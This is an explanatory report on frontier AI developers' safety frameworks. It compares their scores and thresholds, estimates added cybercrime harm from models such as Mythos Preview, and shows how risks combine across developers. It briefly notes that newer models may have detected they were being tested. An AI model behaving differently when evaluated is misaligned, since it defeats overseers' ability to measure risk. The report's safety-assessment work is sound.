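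On each criterion, a company could score 0% for no mention, 100% for an exemplary commitment, or one of five values in between. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. For the timing of tests, Anthropic scored 100% because it set an interval in both months and computing power. Naver scored 90% for testing every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

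Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%. G42 came third with 24%, though the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

| Heading | Median company | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
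| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A score of 34% measures how far a company's safety framework meets the study's criteria, not how much risk the company has removed. Stelling and colleagues checked, for example, whether a framework contains a threshold, and they acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Their standard is also deliberately demanding, because the industries they borrowed from have had decades to develop their methods. They scored only documents, so a company with strong but unpublished practices would score badly.

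The scores also involve judgement. On commitments to halt work when safeguards fall short, xAI scored 50% for saying it "may temporarily" shut down a system, while Microsoft scored no more than 25% even though it states plainly that it will pause development and deployment. An assessor who needs to know what a company will do should therefore read the clause itself. Rankings also depend on the choice of evidence. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind in this study, but 15 points below it in a rating by AI Lab Watch, which also uses evidence from outside the frameworks.

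The findings on individual criteria matter more than the totals for the comparison with a shared goal. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what likelihood of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. An assessor will have to estimate the quantities missing from these frameworks.

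### Why the best of every framework describes no real company

The last column of the table shows what Stelling and colleagues call the "peer ceiling", which combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the best provisions would score 54%, three times the median.

That company would have Amazon's detailed rules for encrypting its models, G42's management risk committee and annual external audits, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, NVIDIA's safety drills and Anthropic's testing schedule. No developer has promised this combination. Even combining OpenAI's whole scores for identification and analysis with Anthropic's for treatment and governance gives an average of just under 38%. The rest of the 54% comes from picking single provisions from different developers.

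Combining the companies' best provisions exaggerates protection because safeguards often depend on one another. Suppose one company's tests catch 90% of its dangerous models, but it acts on only 10% of the warnings. Another company's tests catch only 10%, but it acts on 90% of the warnings. Each stops 9% of its dangerous models. An imaginary company with the better tests and the better response would stop 81%. The same error would affect any estimate that credits the industry with its best provisions. Attackers use models from real companies, and an audit at G42 doesn't make xAI's models safer.

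The peer ceiling is still evidence of what companies consider feasible, since at least one of them has adopted each provision in it. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators offer established practices to copy. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best provisions score poorly, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods. Companies could narrow the governance gap by adopting what others already do, but better risk analysis may need new research.

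There is also reason to be cautious about feasibility, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the highest score came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability. The researchers suggest that a company whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise a great deal while giving up little.

### How the promises have changed

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened the wording of their frameworks in 2025 revisions. In February, xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August it had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind had defined one level of automated AI research as, for example, doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework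 referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and changed a promise to update its safety arguments into a statement that it may do so.

The researchers caution that a company can simplify its public wording while improving its practice, or revise a promise because it was badly designed. But without a published explanation, an outsider can't tell these changes from a retreat. Whatever the reason for the change, the assessor has to replace the stronger wording on the list with the weaker wording.

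The same company can strengthen its commitments in one revision and weaken them in another. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In May it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who try to steal a model. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

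METR and Stelling et al. both assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's 34% score and its place among the six companies with both stopping rules therefore don't carry over to the current policy. The newer Risk Reports and outside reviews might raise some scores, while the weaker stopping rule would lower others.

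The two studies' entries for OpenAI are still usable because they assessed the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company still applies. In August, the company used the framework in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. An assessor should list the two documents separately so that legal duties don't count as voluntary promises.

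The studies describe the other ten companies' wording as it stood in 2025, so an assessor should check for later versions before relying on any of those entries.

### Developers and models that no promise covers

The eight Seoul signatories without a framework account for part of the coverage gap. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung Electronics, are not among METR's twelve. Until these companies set thresholds, nothing can trigger the stopping rule they accepted at Seoul.

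Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and had published no framework. But DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. The text closely resembles the Seoul commitments and sometimes uses identical language, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety.

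The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses them, which is the point that matters most for limiting risk. The Chinese commitments focus more on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and also mention safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI. Under the categories above, most of the promises he describes are procedures.

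The Chinese commitments may carry more weight in China than a similar text would elsewhere. The think tank that announced them belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that led the effort. An earlier pledge by that alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Official backing gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but the text still lacks a threshold.

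Singer concluded in January 2025 that most companies that make powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two texts. Coverage therefore looks nearly complete if any promise counts, but much smaller if the promise must include a stopping rule. The table sorts developers by their strongest voluntary promise at the end of 2025.

| Strongest voluntary promise | Developers |
|---|---|
| Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
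| Framework that lacks at least one of these elements | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Seoul commitments, but no framework in METR's comparison | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Chinese commitments only | DeepSeek and others |

Counting the companies in each row is a poor way to measure the coverage gap. A developer far behind the frontier may add almost no risk, while one uncovered developer with a very capable model could add more than all the others in its row. For each uncovered developer, the assessor needs to know how capable its best model is, who can use it and which safeguards it has in practice. A company that has promised nothing may still take precautions, but it can drop them without breaking a commitment.

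Coverage also varies by danger. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered chemical or biological weapons, six covered automated AI research, and only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, listed manipulation. Cohere explicitly left out models that act on their own because it considered research into that danger still immature. Dangers that nobody has yet identified have almost no coverage. Stelling and colleagues gave every company 10% or less for commitments to look for new kinds of risk. OpenAI had promised a dedicated workstream for this in an early version of its framework.

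Safety commitments are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Once the files are public, most of the deployment safeguards in the frameworks no longer work, because the developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy, limit who has access or withdraw it. Users can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer can still make promises about how it decides whether to release a model. OpenAI, for example, reassesses a model if releasing its weights would make earlier safety reports out of date, and Google DeepMind may accept an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A developer with no framework hasn't made even this kind of promise.

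How much this weakens other companies' promises depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If a company restricts a dangerous ability in its newest model and an open-weight model reaches the same ability six months later, the restriction has kept that ability from the public for six months. An eighteen-month lag would give defenders another year to prepare.

Singer reports that by January 2025, DeepSeek and the Chinese start-up Moonshot had released open reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, about four months after OpenAI first previewed it. By then OpenAI had announced the much stronger o3. One comparison from early 2025 can't establish how far open-weight models lag in late 2026, and it rests on general tests of ability. These models may trail by more or less in biology or hacking, so the assessor needs a recent estimate for each danger.

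## Converting different thresholds into one measure of risk

An assessor can add two promises together only if both state an amount of the same thing. Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, not how much harm to expect from it. So if three developers each keep their models below their own thresholds, nobody can work out from this how much harm they are likely to cause in total.

Anterola and colleagues try to convert the thresholds into one measure, expected harm. Their method produces a dollar figure for cyberattacks but no figure for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they set a limit on the speed of AI progress instead of on harm.

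### How the cyber thresholds differ

The table paraphrases the wording Anterola and colleagues collected from three developers, and Amazon's wording as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

| Developer and level | What a model must do to reach the threshold | What the developer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
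| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Not stated |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them | Publicly available research and tools |
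| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added harm, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. Suppose a model can automate a kind of attack that criminals already carry out cheaply. It could reach OpenAI's "High" level and still add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but deferred setting a threshold. The company dropped the category in February 2026, and the July version doesn't include it. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes tiers of cyber risk but, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, doesn't explicitly link them to thresholds.

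Two models released in April 2026 show the practical effect of these different thresholds. In a test, both attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of "High", yet it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

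Anthropic did take precautions. It offered Mythos models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic hadn't promised in advance to add safeguards at this level of ability.

OpenAI's "Critical" level has no equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although models may now be reaching it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that, after warning about Astra, OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so the definitions may also change.

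### From attempts to expected harm

Quantitative risk modelling breaks a danger into parts that people can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, sets out six steps. Analysts choose specific scenarios, trace how each leads to harm, and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick tests that track the relevant AI abilities, estimate how much AI changes each part of the scenario, and combine the results.

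Anterola and colleagues apply these steps to attack pathways, which are broad groups of similar attacks. For each pathway they calculate expected harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance of success and h the harm per success. They do the calculation once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and subtract. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts that each have a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of damage produce $1 million of expected harm. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 12%, the expected harm is $1.44 million, of which AI added $440,000.

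Developers don't yet share the baseline that this subtraction needs. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares its models with public tools, so its baseline changes whenever somebody publishes a better tool.

The researchers then add up the differences for all the pathways. This can count some harm twice, because one crime may lead to another. For instance, a theft of passwords can lead to an extortion attack on the same company.

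Finally, they multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower if the developer admits only verified users, and higher for an open-weight model.

### The cyber example worked through

Anterola and colleagues take the harm without AI from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and of Americans, and on figures for worldwide security spending. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the researchers treat as a lower bound because many victims never report a crime.

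The researchers divide the $500 billion among ten pathways in five tiers of attacker. The largest pathway in the lowest tier has 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion a year. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview increases attempts by 20%, or 16 million, and that 12% of these additional attempts succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The same calculation for the other nine pathways brings the total added harm to $67.9 billion.

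| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Attempts that AI adds | Success rate of added attempts | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, low skill and high volume | $120 billion | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2 | $140 billion | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.25 billion |
| Tier 3 | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Tier 4 | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
| Tier 5, comparable to states | $30 billion | 2% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01 billion |
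| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The table includes only the attempts that AI adds. It assumes that today's criminals gain nothing from AI, so their attacks cause the same harm with and without the model and cancel out in the subtraction. If AI instead raised their success rates in the lowest three tiers to those in the table, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The researchers compare the result with $1 billion a year, a figure they take from California's definition of catastrophic risk. They use it only as a rough reference, because the law applies to single incidents and most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. The acceptable total would still have to be chosen separately. A $1 billion limit would also be only one five-hundredth of the estimated baseline, so crime statistics couldn't show whether developers had stayed within it.

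### Which inputs come from measurement

Only the baseline and the 60% success rate in tier 3 come directly from outside evidence. The baseline is based on surveys and spending data, and the 60% is based on Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 trials. With so few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 26% to 88%, which would put the total between $58 billion and $76 billion. The trials also used a simulated network, so the rate is only a proxy for success against real companies.

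Anterola and colleagues also estimated the tier 3 success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the measured rate. Using it would lower the total to about $52 billion. The stage estimates came from a different kind of attack, and the researchers do not resolve the discrepancy.

They chose the remaining inputs themselves: how to divide the baseline among the pathways, how many attempts AI adds, the other success rates, and the multipliers for release. They adjusted the ten pathways to sum to $500 billion, so the large share from low-skilled crime is an assumption rather than a finding.

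These choices affect the result more than the model's measured ability does. The researchers calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, and GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the result for Mythos Preview would therefore remain if it had failed every trial.

Other researchers have tried to replace such choices with structured expert judgement. In Murray and colleagues' method, several experts estimate each input. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how analysts turn these estimates into a range of likely values for each input, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The final result is then also a range. Anterola and colleagues used single values and left this step for later, so their $67.9 billion figure has no range.

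In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of them, and the team also used language models to simulate experts. They warned against basing decisions directly on the figures without further validation, because this use of language models is still experimental.

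### How the form of release changes the answer

To calculate the multiplier for release, Anterola and colleagues multiply four factors: how many attackers gain access, how much of the model's ability they can still use, how fast they can work, and how often monitoring misses them. They then add how much access leaks out in other ways. They give each tier of attacker its own multiplier, since a state can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can.

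| Form of release | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Verified users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
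| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

With the central baseline, limiting harm to $1 billion would require safeguards to cut it to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Across the baseline's full interval, this percentage ranges from about 7% down to 0.7%.

The result for verified users depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that verification cuts the harm from tier 3 attackers to 0.9% of its level under public access. That figure was not measured, and neither was the 5% used here for comparison. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, the total rises from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion, which is over the reference.

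The result for public access is harder to overturn. The number of added attempts would have to be 68 times smaller to bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion. AI would then increase attempts in the lowest three tiers by 0.15% to 0.3%, instead of the 10% to 20% the researchers assume.

### A cyber floor without the dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor that isn't derived from the dollar estimate. It would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget is fixed because models do better with more tokens, so a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing with fewer. Higher levels would cover models that find vulnerabilities on their own or break into well-defended targets.

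The researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky result can't decide the outcome. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model with a 5% chance of success on each trial would meet it in about 40% of tests with 10 trials and 92% of tests with 50, so every developer would have to run the same number of trials. Outside testers could already apply such a rule, but no organization yet has the power to enforce it across companies.

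### Why there is no number for biological weapons

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Surveys and breach reports show how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost, but successful sophisticated biological attacks are almost unknown in modern times. There is therefore no record from which to calculate how many attempts to expect, how often they would succeed or how many people they would harm. Experts can estimate these numbers, but no one can check the estimates against past attacks, so Anterola and colleagues put no values into the formula.

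An attack has to pass through several stages, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Breaking an attack down this way shows where help from AI would matter. If a later stage succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that, however much AI improves the planning. Today's tests mostly measure knowledge, which matters most in the early stages, while later stages depend more on materials and practical skill.

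This is less reassuring than it seems. Attackers have a better chance of getting through a stage when there is more than one route. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also make the later stages easier.

Existing experiments don't provide a way to convert different thresholds into one measure of risk. In a 2024 experiment at RAND, a research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic's later trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that the company had set beforehand. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.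 The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. The newer models may also have detected that they were being tested.

Similar wording in the frameworks can't replace this evidence. All three developers have a lower threshold that describes help for people with limited skills or resources. But in April 2026 Anthropic said that its wording was hard to apply with confidence, and that its upper threshold, read literally, already covered "many models". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has since revised that upper threshold.

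Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each of the difficult later stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated improvement passed a level set in advance, such as a doubling. Until those estimates exist, the assessor has to leave the entry for biological weapons blank rather than enter zero.

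### A speed limit for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no single pathway to harm, so an assessor can't count attempts and successes. The three developers already describe the danger in terms of speed. OpenAI's threshold is met when its models improve by as much as they do between generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's is met when the rate of progress doubles, and Google DeepMind's when progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

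Anterola and colleagues show that the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds can amount to the same extra progress. At double the usual speed, a year brings two years of progress, or one extra year. At five times the usual speed, three months bring fifteen months of progress, which is also one extra year. This assumes that "several months" means three and that the usual speed is the same for both companies.

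Their proposed common threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. The speed between two of a company's models is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where C is a model's score and t is its release date. A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times its past trend and the releases are at least three months apart. The trend has to come from a fixed period in the past, or else a steady acceleration would keep raising the standard of comparison.

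For Mythos Preview, the researchers read approximate scores from a chart Anthropic published. The company's score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Its earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast as before, which is below the threshold.

The proposed threshold is loose because the researchers looked for a minimum that all three developers had already accepted. A rate of 2.66 is more than the doubling in Anthropic's own definition, which the company can apply if it expects the faster pace to last. Crossing that threshold also requires a plausible link to automated research. Since July, Anthropic has compared progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended period it had seen without significant help from AI. This could raise the baseline, so Anthropic's threshold may no longer match OpenAI's.

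A company could also progress at four times its usual speed for a year without crossing the common threshold. It would gain three extra years of progress, three times the amount the researchers used to match the two companies' thresholds.

The measure can't separate automated research from other causes of fast progress, such as more computing power. It also works only in hindsight, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. Because the result is a speed, an assessor can't add it to the dollars lost to cybercrime and can use it only as a separate limit.

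### Whether a precise figure hides guesswork

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", which means settling on one number too early and losing sight of the uncertainty and the different ways harm could happen. The cyber example carries this risk. The figure of "$67.9 billion" is too precise for a baseline that could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it the researchers assumed.

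The total also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and test a case where defensive AI cancels part of the harm that AI adds in the lowest two tiers. Even if defensive AI cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. But better defences would also stop ordinary attacks, and a 14% fall in existing cybercrime would offset the whole $67.9 billion. Users of Mythos models in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Nobody knows how many of these vulnerabilities would have been exploited by criminals. The benefit also came from restricted access, so it isn't a reason to give everyone the same models.

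Still, a written estimate at least shows the guesses that a capability threshold leaves unstated, so others can see which ones affect the answer. For example, Anterola and colleagues say their assumption about the most advanced attackers matters little, because that group adds so little to the total. They consider the multipliers for release decisive and list the evidence needed to replace them, such as how often impostors pass identity checks.

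A little of that evidence has since appeared. In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For ordinary users, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For users with the first level of verified access, 4 of 50 attempts succeeded, Help Net Security reports. Without safeguards, the success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat.

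These results only partly determine the multiplier. If the trials were independent, 50 blocked attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, or about 9% of the rate without safeguards. Testers would need about 300 trials without a success to show that the filters had cut the rate to 1.5% of its original level, as the cyber example requires for Mythos Preview.

For verified users, 4 successes in 50 is about 12% of the rate without safeguards, so whether the harm is low enough depends on what share of attackers get a verified account. If one in ten did, and nothing else limited or added to the harm, the harm would fall to about 1.2% of its level under public access, which is low enough. If two in ten did, it would be about 2.4%, which is too high.

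## Adding the risks together

The estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added cybercrime covers one model. Multiplying it by the number of developers with a similar model would overstate the industry's total, because many of the same criminals would use whichever model they could get. The right calculation depends on how the harm arises, and for other dangers a simple sum is correct.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers by cause. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, and misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals people didn't intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, come from how AI changes society and can occur even if no single system behaves badly. Promises about single models don't cover systemic risks, so an assessor has to estimate these risks for the whole industry and count them in the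 coverage gap. Grey and Segerie say that most real cases will mix several causes.

For misuse and accidents, an assessor can use the economics of public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone, whoever pays for them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which separate contributions can combine, and Varian applied them to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In Varian's example, a walled city's safety may depend on the sum of the builders' efforts, on the lowest point of the wall (the weakest link), or, if there are several walls, on the highest one (the best shot). In frontier AI, separate accidents fit the sum, misuse is closer to the weakest link, and some defensive work is closer to the best shot.

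### When expected harms add up

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and it is the easiest quantity to combine. If one developer's models cause an expected 20 deaths a year and another's cause 30, together they cause an expected 50, even if the same event tends to set off accidents involving both.

The assessor has to count each death only once. Suppose criminals with one suitable model would cause 50 deaths a year, and a second, equally capable model would add none because they need only one. The true total is 50. But the assessor would attribute 50 deaths to each model, for a sum of 100, by comparing each with a world without AI, and would attribute none to either by comparing each with a world that already has the other model. The assessor can avoid both errors by assigning each expected attack to the model the attackers would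 use, or by estimating the harm from all models at once.

With no figure yet for biological weapons, any total for misuse is only a minimum.

### The chance of at least one accident

A goal may limit the chance of a disaster instead of the expected harm. Suppose each of n developers has a chance p of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that the accidents are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely. Each developer gets through the year safely with a chance of 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one accident is

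1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the developers have different risks, the assessor multiplies their separate chances of a safe year and subtracts the result from 1.

The following example uses invented figures. Society will accept at most a 1% chance each year that any developer causes a serious accident, and five developers each promise to keep their own risk at or below 1%. If each developer uses its full allowance, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9% a year, even though all five have kept their promises. Over ten years, the chance rises to 39.5%. To meet the shared limit, each developer would have to keep its annual risk at or below about 0.2%.

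| Developers | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Five at 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Four at 0.2% and one at 5% | 5.8% | 44.7% |
| Five at 1% and a sixth, uncommitted, at 5% | 9.7% | 63.8% |

If four developers each have a yearly risk of 0.2% and a fifth has a risk of 5%, nearly all the total risk comes from the fifth. Eliminating the risk from the other four would lower the yearly total only from 5.8% to 5%, while halving the fifth developer's risk would lower it to 3.3%.

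The aggregation gap in this example has two parts. If five developers each hold their risk to the 1% they promised, the total exceeds the limit by 3.9 percentage points, which is the ambition gap. The sixth developer has promised nothing, and the 4.8 points it adds are the coverage gap. Stricter promises from the first five would shrink the ambition gap but would not change the sixth developer's 5% risk.

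### Failures with a shared cause

Accidents at different developers are unlikely to be fully independent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, treats this as part of a broader theme, "Individual safety does not establish collective safety". It was the rarest theme in the review, with only six papers addressing it across the two fields. One concern in that literature is that AI agents that share some components could also share weaknesses.

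Developers might fail together for several reasons. If they use similar methods to train models to refuse dangerous requests, one trick could work on all the models. If they rent computers from the same supplier, a single break-in could expose several companies' weights. And if they rely on the same test, they all miss any danger that the test misses.

The next table keeps the invented 1% risk for each of five developers but varies how much of that risk comes from a shared cause that makes all five fail at once.

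| Share of each developer's risk that comes from the shared cause | At least one accident in a year | Two or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Every row has the same expected number of accidents, 0.05 a year. A shared cause concentrates them in fewer years, so it lowers the chance of at least one accident and raises the chance of several together. If five accidents together do five times the harm of one, expected harm stays the same. Expected harm rises if hospitals and security teams can cope with one emergency but not five, or if the companies are too busy with their own failures to help one another.

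Whether developers together meet a safety goal can therefore depend on how the goal is worded. Suppose society limits the chance of any accident to 1% a year and the chance of two or more to 0.1%. If five developers each have a 1% chance of an accident a year and their risks are independent, they exceed the first limit almost fivefold and narrowly meet the second. If all their risk comes from one shared cause that would make them all have accidents together, they meet the first limit and exceed the second tenfold.

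An assessor who doesn't know how closely the failures are linked can still bound the chance of at least one accident. It is at least the risk of the riskiest developer and at most the sum of all the developers' risks, which for the five developers means between 1% and 5%. They would therefore meet a goal of 6% and miss a goal of 0.5%, however closely their failures are linked. To tell whether they meet a goal of 2%, the assessor would need evidence about how closely the failures are linked.

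Shared tests can also make every estimate wrong in the same direction. If all five developers use a test that understates the risk tenfold, each one's true risk is 10% a year rather than 1%. The chance of at least one accident among them is then 41% a year, assuming the accidents are independent. Comparing the companies' results wouldn't expose the error, because they would all be too low by the same factor.

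### How nuclear power handles the same sum

Nuclear regulators have long limited the risk from each reactor while the number of reactors has changed. They pay particular attention to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. According to Proske, of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a target in 1982 of one chance in 10,000 of core damage per reactor per year.

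*Age Distribution* (2026), a table from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists 417 power reactors. If each ran at exactly that level of risk, core damage would be expected somewhere in the world about once every 24 years. This isn't a forecast, since the American target doesn't bind other countries and many reactors may do better. PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) reports that about 70 more reactors are under construction. If they all started up and none closed, the interval would shrink to about 20 years, even though each reactor still met the target.

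The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) did this calculation for the United States. The researchers estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which gave 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980. They predicted that the most likely kind of core melt would kill nobody, and put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at 1 in a million a year for all 100 reactors combined.

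The researchers refused to multiply by 1,000 to get the risk for a much larger number of reactors in the year 2000. They argued that new reactors would be different, and that experience with cars and aircraft showed that accidents per unit fall as people build more of them. That argument is weaker for frontier AI. A new model may have better safeguards than the last one, but it is also more capable, so its risk could be higher or lower, and the assessor has to estimate it again for each generation.

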